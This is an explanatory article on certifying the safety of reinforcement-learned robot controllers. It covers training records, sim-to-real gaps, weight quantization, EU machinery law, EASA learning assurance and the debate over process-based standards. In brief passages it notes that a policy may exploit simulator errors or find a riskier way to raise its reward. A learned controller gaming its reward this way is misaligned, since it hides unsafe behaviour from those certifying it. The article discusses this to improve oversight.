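# Certifying the safety of learned robot controllers through evidence about their training process

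## Learned controllers and the evidence a certifier can examine

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands, many times a second. Engineers have traditionally written it by hand from a mathematical model of the robot. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer develops the controller by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts the controller to score higher. This produces a policy, a function that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training. A learned controller is a policy together with the software that runs it on the robot.

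Such policies can make robots walk, grasp and fly, and have beaten human champions at drone racing. They are much rarer where a failure could hurt someone. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in industrial processes, learned policies often outperform classical controllers in simulation but seldom reach production. It attributes this to the lack of a principled way to determine whether a given policy is safe to deploy. Certification answers that question with a formal decision by a regulator or independent body that a product meets stated safety requirements. Nobody designed the policy line by line, so the certifier has no design to read. Developers have plenty of evidence about how they trained it, but it is hard to know how much that evidence reveals about the deployed robot.

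### Training a delivery robot

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents a small example in which a vehicle with two driven wheels must carry goods to a destination, avoid one obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. Its controller receives 48 range readings, one each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle in each of 16 directions around the vehicle. It outputs a speed for each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

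Training takes place in a simulator, a program that computes where the vehicle ends up after each command. In each attempt at the task, called an episode, the simulator places the vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle at random, and the policy drives until it arrives, collides or runs out of its 500 time steps. At each step a reward function returns a number, which is positive if the vehicle has moved closer to the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The learning algorithm uses these numbers to adjust the weights so that the policy favours actions that led to more reward. The developers in the example planned to start with 500 episodes and train for longer if the curves had not settled.

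The usual formal description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ (everything about the vehicle and the floor that bears on what happens next), a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T$ that gives the next state or the probabilities of the possible next states, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

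$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t=\pi(s_t),$$

which is the discounted sum of rewards, averaged over random starting positions and whatever else is left to chance. Training searches for a policy that makes $J$ as large as possible. If engineers know $T$ and can observe the state, they can often plan good actions directly. As Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, reinforcement learning is for the case where they do not know $T$ and must work from samples of what happened. A real robot also never sees the full state, only its sensor readings, so in practice the policy acts on an estimate.

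Training involves random choices of initial weights, object placement and exploratory actions. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and a different seed yields a different policy from the same code. One good run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. *PhySA* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, reports a single run that reduced a measure of jerky joint motion by 59.5%. Three replications averaged a 7.2% reduction, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

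When the developers are satisfied they copy the weights to the computer on the robot. This step, from simulator to hardware, is called transfer.

### What the certifier has to decide

Safety engineers start from hazards. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) uses "hazard" to mean a potential source of harm, and "accident" to mean the harm that results when a hazard is not controlled well enough. A loaded vehicle moving towards a person, for example, is a hazard. *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?* (Rushby, 2006) describes the next steps as judgment, analysis, and judgment again. People first narrow the enormous list of things that might go wrong, technical work then produces evidence about those that remain, and people decide whether that evidence is good enough.

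The requirements themselves can be numbers. Imrie and colleagues ask that their vehicle reach its destination before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6, that it spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and that it collide in at most one mission in ten. Those are teaching values. For a robot that works among people, a requirement might read: at most one collision in 10,000 missions, or

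$$P(\text{collision during a mission})\le 10^{-4}.$$

This probability must refer to missions within a stated operational domain, the set of conditions in which the controller is meant to work (floors, loads, lighting, crowds). Industry has long used such probabilities. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) reproduces the four integrity levels of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety functions. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level corresponds to a probability of dangerous failure between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ per hour, and the highest to one between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$.

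A high expected return does not show that a policy meets such a requirement. With the penalties above and no discounting, a policy that collides once in 1,000 missions loses 0.01 of average return to collisions, and one that collides once in 10,000 loses 0.001. The difference of 0.009 is smaller than the penalty for spending an average of one tenth of a time step in an unsafe zone. The two policies would look the same on a plot of return against training time, even though the first collides ten times as often as the requirement allows and the second meets it.

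### Why there is nothing to trace

Ordinary software assurance depends on traceability. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results (*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, 2023). Each line of code must also trace back to a requirement. In a delivery robot with hand-written code, the requirement "stop if an obstacle is within 30 cm" would trace to a comparison in the source code that an inspector could point to.

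A trained policy has no line of code that corresponds to a requirement. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, trained a policy for a small wheeled robot in simulation. The network is tiny by current standards, with 29 inputs, two layers of 256 units and two outputs, but it still has 73,986 adjustable numbers. The code that evaluates it multiplies, adds and applies a fixed curve, and would be the same for a policy that drove into walls. The adjustable numbers determine all the policy's behaviour, and no single one corresponds to a requirement.

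Test coverage fails in a similar way. Inspectors normally check that the tests have run every part of the code, because an untested part may hide an unintended function. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites a case in which one randomly picked input reached 100% coverage of a network's code. Full coverage is therefore easy to reach and means very little. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, list a design "done by humans for humans" among the premises of current certification.

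A neural network with frozen weights and no deliberate randomness can always give the same output for the same input. When Irfan and colleagues repeated a failed run, the faulty commands came back identical, bit for bit. Some writers nevertheless locate the problem in unpredictability, which is misleading for the robots considered here. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), for example, holds that neural networks violate the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. It makes a sounder point when it quotes EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean, on how the link between requirements and implementation is now statistical. Bragg and Habli's worry that tomorrow's program may decide differently from today's concerns robots that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes the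 same distinction in a roadmap quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. It considers safety assurance possible during design and validation for "learned" AI, which no longer changes, and the delivery robot is of this kind.

### Process evidence and product evidence

Process evidence is evidence about how a controller was made (plans, logs, data, the reward function, the training method). Product evidence is evidence about the finished controller, such as tests, proofs and operating records. Both the distinction and the dispute over it are much older than learned controllers.

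Habli and colleagues attribute the prominence of process evidence to the limits of statistical testing. Testing before release can generally demonstrate software failure rates of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ per hour. The most critical aircraft software corresponds to a rate of $10^{-9}$ per flying hour, and they cite an estimate that testing to that level would take 114,155 years. Standards therefore prescribed development processes, which were stricter where failure would be worse, and accepted compliance in place of a measured failure rate. Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" in this approach because good methods need not yield a low failure rate. They quote an earlier assessment by McDermid that found no support for the belief that stricter processes produce software that fails less often.

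They still use process evidence to show whether the product evidence deserves trust. A report of 1,000 successful tests is worth more if the testers were independent of the designers and ran the final code on the target hardware. Similarly, a record of the delivery robot's training run could support a test report by showing that the tests used the weights the maker shipped, but it would not by itself show that the robot avoids people.

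In a conventional project, process evidence includes reviews by people who understood the code, but no one understands a learned controller's weights in that sense. However, training is a computation, so developers can log it in full and, with care, repeat it, which nobody can do with the work of a team of programmers. The record has to include the actual code, because a published description may not match it. For example, Imrie and colleagues print a reward formula that subtracts a penalty that already has a minus sign, so, read literally, it would reward the vehicle for collisions. Their test results suggest that the program did something else, but a certifier would need the code to confirm this.

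It helps to classify evidence by what it describes. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) sorts roughly 150 methods for checking robot policies partly in this way, by whether the resulting score describes a behaviour, the policy or the training data. For certification, four objects matter: the training run, the weights, the weights running in a simulator, and the whole robot in use.

| Evidence | Object it is about | What it can show directly |
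|---|---|---|
| Training record: code, settings, simulator version, seeds, metrics, saved weights | The training run | Which run produced these weights, and how that run went |
| Constrained training, which maximises reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit | The training run | What the run aimed at and which costs it counted |
| Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the policy | The weights, sometimes joined to equations for the robot's motion | That a property holds for every input in a stated range |
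| Statistical guarantees from training or test episodes | Usually the weights running in a simulator | A limit on the failure rate under the sampled conditions |
| Safety cases (structured safety arguments) and operating records | The whole robot in use | Why the maker considers a stated use acceptably safe, and what has happened so far |

Laws and standards determine which of these objects a maker has to produce. Experiments that compare training results with later behaviour concern the steps between them, where most problems arise.

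### From the training run to the robot in use

The conclusion can change when only the starting positions in the tests change. In Imrie and colleagues' example, the developers ran 1,000 trials with random placements, and their vehicle reached its goal in 60.2% of them, just above the required 60%. A separate verification team got 60.8% from 500 random trials. The team then ran 250 trials with the same weights and simulator, but started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, over the limit of 20, so the vehicle missed two of its three requirements.

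Suppose the delivery robot learns in a simulator whose floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8. It can stop from 1 metre per second in about 6 cm, so the policy may learn to brake 10 cm before an obstacle. If the simulator's friction coefficient is changed to 0.3, the robot needs about 17 cm to stop, and the claim "this policy never collides" would no longer be true.

Differences of this size occur in practice. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained humanoid policies to imitate recorded movements and transferred them between four widely used simulators. Policies trained in IsaacGym succeeded in every attempt there, but in only 50% of attempts in MuJoCo, 32.1% in IsaacSim and 22.9% in Genesis. For policies trained in IsaacSim, the success rate fell from 95.7% there to 3.6% in MuJoCo. A common remedy is to vary friction, mass and similar quantities at random during training,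 but on one test motion, policies trained this way still succeeded in only 10% of attempts in MuJoCo.

The cause can be a single setting. *SKooP* (2026), on legged robots, notes that IsaacGym by default gives the motors' rotors no inertia, which causes failure in MuJoCo. In *∇Mimic* (2026), switching on collisions between parts of the robot's own body lowered one policy's score from 0.87 to 0.75. But in the same work, fully trained policies moved between two simulators without measurable loss once both used the same robot model and solver settings. A certifier who reads "tested in simulation" would therefore want to know the simulator's version and settings.

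The physical world is one more change of this sort, and nobody can look up its settings. The simulation gap is the difference between the simulator in which a policy was trained and the physical world in which it runs. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate this difference between environments from its effect on a particular policy, which they call the performance gap:

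$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi)=\left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|.$$

$G_{\text{perf}}$ can be small even when the simulator is inexact, because a robust policy can tolerate errors in the physics. A policy can also exploit those errors to score well in simulation. Because $G_{\text{perf}}$ compares expected returns, a small value does not establish the rate of rare collisions, for the reason given in the arithmetic above. Researchers often test a policy trained in one simulator in a second simulator before running it on hardware. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this protects the equipment but does not fully address the gap to the real robot.

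**Compressed weights.** Small onboard computers often cannot afford the precision used in training, so developers round the weights or remove parts of the network. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give an example that fits on one line:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\,2x_1-3x_2)+\max(0,\,x_1+4x_2).$$

The output must stay at or above 2.7. For the inputs 0.749 and 0.498, exact arithmetic gives 0.004 + 2.741 = 2.745, which passes. Keeping only six binary digits after the point reduces the inputs to about 0.734 and 0.484 and the output to about 2.69, which fails. A proof that the function meets the requirement in exact arithmetic therefore doesn't establish that it does so at this lower precision.

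Irfan and colleagues studied the same problem in a driving policy. Their full network passed all five simulated driving tests, but it failed all five after they cut it to 6,210 parameters. When they retrained the small network to copy the large one across all five tests, it passed them all. They then rounded it to 8-bit integers. It still followed lanes and avoided pedestrians on the open loop, but it failed both tests with a stop sign because the robot stopped correctly at the line and never set off again. Another 8-bit version, trained with the rounding applied, drove through the line in four of eight episodes of one stop-sign test and seven of eight of the other. This second version nevertheless scored better than the first on the usual measure, which is how closely the commands match the original's.

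The same 8-bit procedure left the full-size network's results on all five tests intact, so rounding alone was not to blame. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) matches full-precision returns with weights of only two or three bits, though in simulation and with return as the measure. Eight episodes per test and one small network are too little evidence for a general rule, but they show that a test report for the weights produced by training does not automatically cover the weights on the robot. EASA and Daedalean call it a fundamental requirement that guarantees survive the move from the development environment to the operational platform.

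**A new sensor** can change how the robot behaves even if the weights stay identical. The simulated vehicle has separate readings for goals, zones and obstacles. A laser scanner on a real floor returns distances without labels, so other software has to produce the 48 numbers that the policy expects, and any mistake in that software becomes a mistake of the learned controller. If the maker replaces wide-angle ultrasonic sensors with narrow laser beams in the same 16 directions, neighbouring beams are 39 cm apart at a distance of one metre. A chair leg between two beams produces no reading, so the policy drives on as it would across an empty floor, even though every earlier simulator result is still correct.

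Imrie and colleagues anticipate part of this when they ask that the simulated inputs mirror those of the deployed system, but there are many things to mirror. For example, their simulated vehicle uses energy at a constant rate whatever it does, and one of its three requirements is to arrive before the energy runs out. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real batteries lose voltage under load and change with temperature and age, and that simulators rarely model them.

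## What laws and safety standards ask to see

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is the law that most directly covers a robot like the delivery vehicle. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The maker of a machine must assess its risks, meet a list of health and safety requirements, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. The maker does all this alone for most machines, but some also require the involvement of a notified body, a testing or certification organisation appointed by a member state. The Regulation excludes cars, most aircraft, military and police machines, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories, so many of the robots in the research literature would not have to meet it.

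### When a notified body has to take part

Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists six categories for which the maker must use a notified body. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The maker of a hand-fed circular saw, which is in Part B, can skip the notified body by following a harmonised standard (a European standard that the law accepts as a way to show compliance), if the standard covers all the relevant requirements. Makers of learned safety components do not have this option, as the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm.

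Makers can choose among three procedures. In type-examination, the notified body examines the product's design, and the maker then ensures that every unit matches that design. In unit verification, the notified body examines one machine. Under full quality assurance, it approves and audits the maker's quality system for design, production and testing. A maker can therefore rely mainly on product evidence or mainly on process evidence, and the law does not rank the two.

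The European Union puts a category in Part A only if it carries a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology. Both of these further conditions apply to learned controllers today. The Commission can move a category to Part B or drop it, so the obligation may loosen once standards exist.

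A notified body must assess only the learned system built into a machine, not the whole machine, according to guidance that the notified bodies wrote for themselves, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). If the delivery robot uses a learned system to detect people, the notified body assesses that system, and the maker alone assesses the brakes, the tyres and the load, although whether the robot stops in time depends on all of them.

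### Controllers that perform no safety function

Both machine-learning categories apply only to systems that ensure a safety function, which the European Union defines as a function that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Driving to a destination is not obviously such a function. Suppose the maker fits a conventional laser scanner with a circuit that stops the motors when anything comes within 50 cm. This protective measure overrides the policy at any commanded speed, so the maker can argue that the policy ensures no safety function and that no notified body needs to look at it. That argument fails if the maker relies on the policy itself to keep clear of people.

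This is often good engineering, because a simple circuit is much easier to check than a neural network. A safety filter, which checks each action a policy proposes and replaces it if necessary, can serve the same purpose, although a filter that itself uses machine learning may fall into the category the maker hoped to avoid. But the circuit has to cover every serious hazard the policy can cause. A sudden stop protects a person in front of the robot, but it might tip a tall load onto someone beside it. The Regulation's general requirements still apply to the policy, including the requirement that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Without a notified body, though, only the maker assesses whether the policy meets them.

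### Whether a frozen policy is "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and the delivery robot's policy does not change after training. Intertek (2025), a commercial testing company, argues that the term still covers such policies, explicitly including those trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen, because the risks come from the behaviour being learned, whenever the learning took place. This is a fair account of the risk, since the humanoid policies whose success rate fell from near-perfect in one simulator to a few per cent in another were all frozen. But it is mostly an argument about what the law should cover, and Intertek cites no clause that supports it. Intertek also sells assurance services for AI systems.

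The wording somewhat supports a narrower reading. The safety requirements in Annex III require makers to consider hazards that could arise during a machine's life as "an intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, and a frozen policy has no such evolution. Another clause forbids dangerous changes to settings or rules that the machine generates itself, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase", which suggests a machine that learns in use. If every trained network were self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would also be redundant alongside "using machine learning approaches".

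Other clauses fit the broad reading just as well. The European Union requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and movement space and to record safety-related decisions, and both requirements make sense for a frozen policy. The narrow reading seems to fit the law's wording somewhat better, and the broad reading its purpose.

The dispute matters less for devices that detect people, because Part B of Annex I includes them. If a learned person detector falls outside Part A because its weights are frozen, its maker still needs a notified body unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that no harmonised standards on AI are yet available under the Regulation. A frozen policy that keeps a robot arm from striking people by planning around them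 might belong to neither part, and its maker could then certify it without outside review.

The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide that could settle the matter in practice, though not in law. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which tracks its progress, reports that the first four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, received approval on 5 November 2026. By October, even the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI-based safety functions. A maker who must decide in January 2027 may therefore have to do so without it.

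### What the technical file has to contain

The maker must keep the technical file for at least ten years. These are the provisions on files and logs that matter most for a learned controller:

| Provision | What the maker must supply or enable | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point (g) | Reports of design calculations, tests and inspections | The finished design |
| Annex IV, point (m) | Source code or programming logic of safety-related software, if an authority shows that it needs them | The program on the machine |
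| Annex IV, point (n) | A description of the system and of the data, development, testing and validation processes | The training run, in outline |
| Annex III, 1.2.1, on all control systems | A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years | The machine in use |
| Annex III, 1.2.1, on self-evolving systems | Data on safety-related decisions, kept for one year | The machine in use |

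Point (n) is the only one that clearly covers training. It applies to sensor-fed, remotely driven or autonomous machines whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data. It does not mention machine learning or self-evolution, so it covers frozen policies too. But it requires only a description, "where appropriate". For the delivery robot, a page might be enough, naming the simulator, giving the number of episodes, stating that the starting positions were random and summarising the tests. The clause does not mention the reward function, the seeds, the simulator's settings or the saved weights. An authority can later demand all the documents it needs to establish conformity, but a maker who never kept the seeds or the settings cannot produce them.

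Point (m) is weaker than it sounds. The European Union defines source code as the installed software in a programming language, in a form that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". Weights do not fit that definition, and an inspector cannot learn how the robot drives from the short program that evaluates them. "Programming logic" might cover the weights, but they are of little use to an inspector who cannot run them.

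The logs begin only after sale. A policy also has no written reasoning to record, so in practice its decision log would hold the sensor readings, the commands and the version of the weights. An investigator can run the same weights on the same inputs to reproduce a faulty command exactly, as Irfan and colleagues did, and then vary the inputs to see what caused it. The one-year limit is a drawback because a collision that happens once in several years of operation may have no earlier near misses on record to compare with. The machine must also be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely. If the maker includes a fingerprint of the weights in that information, an inspector can check whether the policy on the robot is the one in the test report.

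It is less clear when retraining requires a new assessment. A "substantial modification" does, but the definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create or increase a risk, and that require new protective measures. A manufacturer who plans from the start to release retrained weights could argue that no such update qualifies. The manufacturer must still keep the product in conformity. The version log would show that the weights had changed but not whether the new policy is as safe as the old one, since even retraining with a different random seed can change the robot's behaviour.

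### The Digital Omnibus and the dates that follow from it

The AI Act, the general European law on artificial intelligence, was due to apply to learned safety components in machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law published on 24 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, changed this so that only a few articles of the AI Act apply to machinery. In return, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by a delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts under powers in the law and that Parliament or the Council can block. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission for occupational safety and standards, describes this as a late amendment that long remained contentious. EUROGIP thinks the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but the effect will depend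 on what the delegated act contains.

The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness. It must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The AI Act covers training in more detail than the Machinery Regulation does. It requires documentation of the main design choices, the training methods and what the system is designed to optimise for, which in reinforcement learning is the reward function. If the delegated act carries over this documentation requirement in full, the maker will have to document much of what a training record contains.

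The rules on data are harder to apply to reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act, as amended, applies its quality criteria to training, validation and testing data sets "whenever such data sets are used". The delivery robot's policy learned from episodes that the simulator generated during training, so the robot's maker could argue that there was no data set to assess. A requirement for reinforcement learning would have to cover the simulator and the range of situations it produces.

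The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The definition includes AI systems whose failure would endanger people and excludes those that only serve automation or convenience, with no bearing on safety. A driving policy might therefore count as a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. To be high-risk under the AI Act, it must also require a third-party assessment under product law. For machinery, that depends on whether the policy is "self-evolving". If a frozen policy is not, its maker may avoid both the notified body and the new AI requirements.

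The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but the delegated act need not apply until 2 August 2028. For up to eighteen months, notified bodies may therefore have to assess learned safety components against the current, more limited requirements. In the meantime, a maker can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show conformity. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) counts one such standard, a process standard for quality management in organisations that provide AI systems.

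### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation has the most detailed official account of what evidence about training should look like. EASA, the European regulator, uses the term "learning assurance" for planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the resulting system meets its requirements and performs well on inputs that were not part of its training. EASA describes learning assurance in a series of concept papers, which are guidance and not law.

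Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with the left side running down from requirements to code and the right side running back up through tests of increasingly large parts. EASA's version is a W because it verifies the learned function twice, once after training and again after conversion to the form that runs on the aircraft.

1. **Requirements.** The developers state what the learned component must do and define its operational domain.
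2. **Data management.** They collect and prepare data, show that it covers the domain in realistic proportions, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the type of network, the training algorithm, the settings and the measures of success, and record their reasons.
4. **Training.** They run the algorithm and compare candidate models on the validation data.
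5. **Learning process verification.** They measure the chosen model on test data that played no part in training, and examine how far small changes in the data or the inputs alter the result.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the model for the onboard computer, for example by rounding its weights.
7. **Verification of the converted model.** They repeat the checks on the target hardware and integrate the model with the rest of the system.
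8. **Independent verification.** People other than the developers check the handling of the data and the learning process from beginning to end.

The second half of the W deals with a problem that cannot show up in a good training record. Step 7 would expose the 8-bit driving policy's failure to set off again from a stop sign, if the repeated tests included a stop sign.

Reinforcement learning fits the first half poorly because steps 2 to 5 assume that the data exists before training and stays the same. A policy that learns by trial and error influences its own data. If it learns early on to avoid a narrow passage, it gathers little further experience there, and a test over random starting positions may rarely include that passage. Developers would have to show that the simulator is accurate and that the policy encountered difficult situations often enough during training, rather than that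 the data is representative. They would also have to justify the reward function, since a mistake in it affects everything the policy learns.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. It also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may supervise from a distance or be absent altogether. Such systems may lack a pilot who can take over, a safeguard that does not depend on the learned policy. EASA's consultation page offers only the proposed issue, so its treatment of reinforcement learning may still change.

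The Omnibus affects aviation less than machinery. When the Commission adopts aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's requirements "into account", but for machinery it must ensure that they are "reflected".

### Functional-safety and robot standards

Functional safety concerns systems that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as the circuit that stops the delivery robot. The general standard is IEC 61508, whose integrity levels set the failure rates given earlier. Its 2010 edition contains little about machine learning and recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any integrity level above the lowest.

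IBF Solutions names two technical reports that begin to fill the gap. ISO/TR 22100-5:2021 discusses how machine learning affects the risk assessment of machinery, and ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 covers AI and functional safety. Technical reports cannot set requirements, so nobody can certify a product against them. The successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, specifies protective functions such as stops and speed limits, but not how a developer trains a policy. The European Commission has had about 670 machinery standards reviewed against the new Regulation and plans to restrict their legal effect where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety.

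Standards for legged and humanoid robots are still unpublished, and the existing rules are hard to apply to them. The Machinery Regulation requires a normal stop to cut power to the motors once the machine has stopped, and an emergency stop to create no additional risk. A wheeled robot can usually do both, but a standing humanoid falls over without power. The Regulation also allows a monitored stop with the power on, but the robot then depends on its balance controller to stay upright. If that controller is a learned policy, it is hard to argue that the policy performs no safety function.

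### The dispute over process-based standards

Full quality assurance and much of learning assurance rest on the idea that a good process is evidence of a good product. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, is the best-known application of this idea. It grades software by how severe the effects of a failure would be. For the most critical grade, developers must satisfy 71 objectives, including reviews, traceability and thorough tests of the code. The least demanding grade with any objectives has 26, and no objective at any grade requires a measured failure rate.

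Defenders of this approach argue that regulators have no better evidence to ask for. Testing cannot reach the failure rates expected of critical aircraft software, so a regulator who insisted on direct evidence of those rates would have to approve nothing or accept a number that no one could justify. Each required activity guards against a known source of error, and skipping one leaves that source unguarded. Reviews catch misread requirements, for example, and tracing catches code that no requirement calls for. Defenders can also point to decades of airline service in which coding errors have very rarely caused accidents. A fixed list also tells every applicant in advance what to produce, and it keeps the verdict from depending on how persuasive a particular safety argument is.

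The US National Research Council made the best-known case against this in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). Following a process shows that the developers were diligent, but not that the system is dependable. This is the inductive gap that Habli and colleagues describe. Airliners may owe their safety record as much to experienced engineers, backup systems and a strong safety culture as to the standard. The Council wanted developers to state explicitly what the system must reliably do and in what environment, and to support those claims with evidence about the system itself. It still valued a disciplined process, partly because without one nobody can be sure that the evidence applies to the version that was shipped. Safety-case methods, such as AMLAS-RL, which Imrie and colleagues apply to the delivery vehicle, also begin with claims about the product.

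For learned controllers, the critics have the stronger case. Aircraft software has a good record, but people wrote that code and traced it to requirements, and learning assurance has no comparable record. The defenders are right that testing has limits, since simulated tests do not cover the real robot. But a process can determine its product only weakly. The *PhySA* replications failed to reproduce the first run's large improvement, and an auditor who looked only at the procedure would have had no reason to expect such different results.

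The same experiment suggests how process evidence could improve. A maker can train twenty policies by one procedure with different seeds, test them all, and report how many met the requirement. This would measure how reliably the procedure works, so the maker would not have to assume it. Nobody can afford the equivalent for flight software, which would mean having twenty teams write the same program. The policy on the robot would still need its own tests.

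## Records of a training run

A training record is the stored account of each run. It gives the certifier something to check when a maker reports, for example, that seventeen of twenty policies met the requirement. Without it, the certifier has to trust that the maker didn't train sixty policies and report only twenty. Most of what this section describes goes beyond the brief description of training that the Machinery Regulation requires.

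### What a complete record contains

| Item | What an inspector can find out from it |
|---|---|
| Training code and library versions | Whether the program matches the maker's description of it |
| Simulator version and settings | Which physics the policy learned in |
| Reward and cost functions | Which behaviour earned reward, and whether the maker counted collisions separately |
| Randomisation ranges | Which floors, loads and sensor errors the policy met in training |
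| Seeds and hardware | Whether somebody else can repeat the run |
| Curves of reward and of safety violations | Whether training had settled, and when collisions rose or fell |
| Intermediate weights | Whether a stretch of the training, run again, leads to the same result |
| Failed and discarded runs | How reliably the procedure works, and how many candidates the maker chose from |

The two curves have to be separate because, as the earlier arithmetic showed, a reward curve can hide a tenfold difference in collisions. The violation curve does not give the finished policy's collision rate, since it counts collisions by a policy that was still changing and trying random actions. It is more useful as a warning. If collisions jump late in training while reward keeps rising, the policy may have found a faster, riskier way to score, and the inspector can ask for the weights from before and after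 the jump.

Intermediate weights take up too little storage to justify leaving them out, at least for small policies. The weights of Irfan and colleagues' full-size driving policy take up about 0.3 MB. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two more numbers for each weight, which are needed to resume training exactly. A snapshot that includes them therefore takes up about 0.9 MB, and 10,000 snapshots take up about 9 GB.

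A record of settings also omits the reasons for them. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) therefore ask for a development log that justifies each key decision.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that developers run several seeds, save enough to rerun each one, and measure how much the results vary. It does not require a rerun to match the original bit for bit. This is enough to judge whether a procedure works reliably, but an inspector who wants to know whether the procedure produced a particular set of weights needs a much closer match.

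### RoboLineage, a working example

*RoboLineage* (2026) describes an open-source system that keeps such records for robot arms and humanoids. It is designed for imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recordings of a task, typically made while a person steers the robot. After each recorded attempt, the system uses an AI model that can interpret images to check whether the task succeeded and whether the recording is fit for training. A person reviews doubtful cases.

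An inspector would start from the weights on the robot and work backwards. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, identifies the weights and leads to the entry for that policy. The entry lists the policy's predecessor, the version of the training code, a hash of the command that started the training, the measured results, and a "dataset lock". The lock, which the system writes before training begins, lists every recording in the training set and its hash. The inspector can use the lock to open each recording, the review that admitted it, the video frames used in that review, and any change a person made to the verdict.

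The links also lead forward to the trials of the finished policy and to a recommendation to deploy it, hold it, return to an older policy or collect more data. A crashed training run leaves an entry with its command, logs and error type. Corrections become new entries and do not replace the old ones.

The evaluation mostly measures how well the system reviews recordings and how much work it saves. On 500 recordings of 25 tasks, its decisions about what to do with each recording matched those of experts 96.4% of the time. It let 4 of the 194 recordings that the experts had rejected into the training set (2.1%), compared with 16% when the same AI model only watched the video. In one of the four cases, a stack of cubes looked stable in the last frame and then slid. Policies trained on the system's selections succeeded in 92.7% of trials, compared with 93.1% for those trained on experts' selections.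 People spent 54 minutes instead of 130 on each round of 30 recordings. The structured records took up 68 KiB per attempt, less than a thousandth of the space of the raw recordings.

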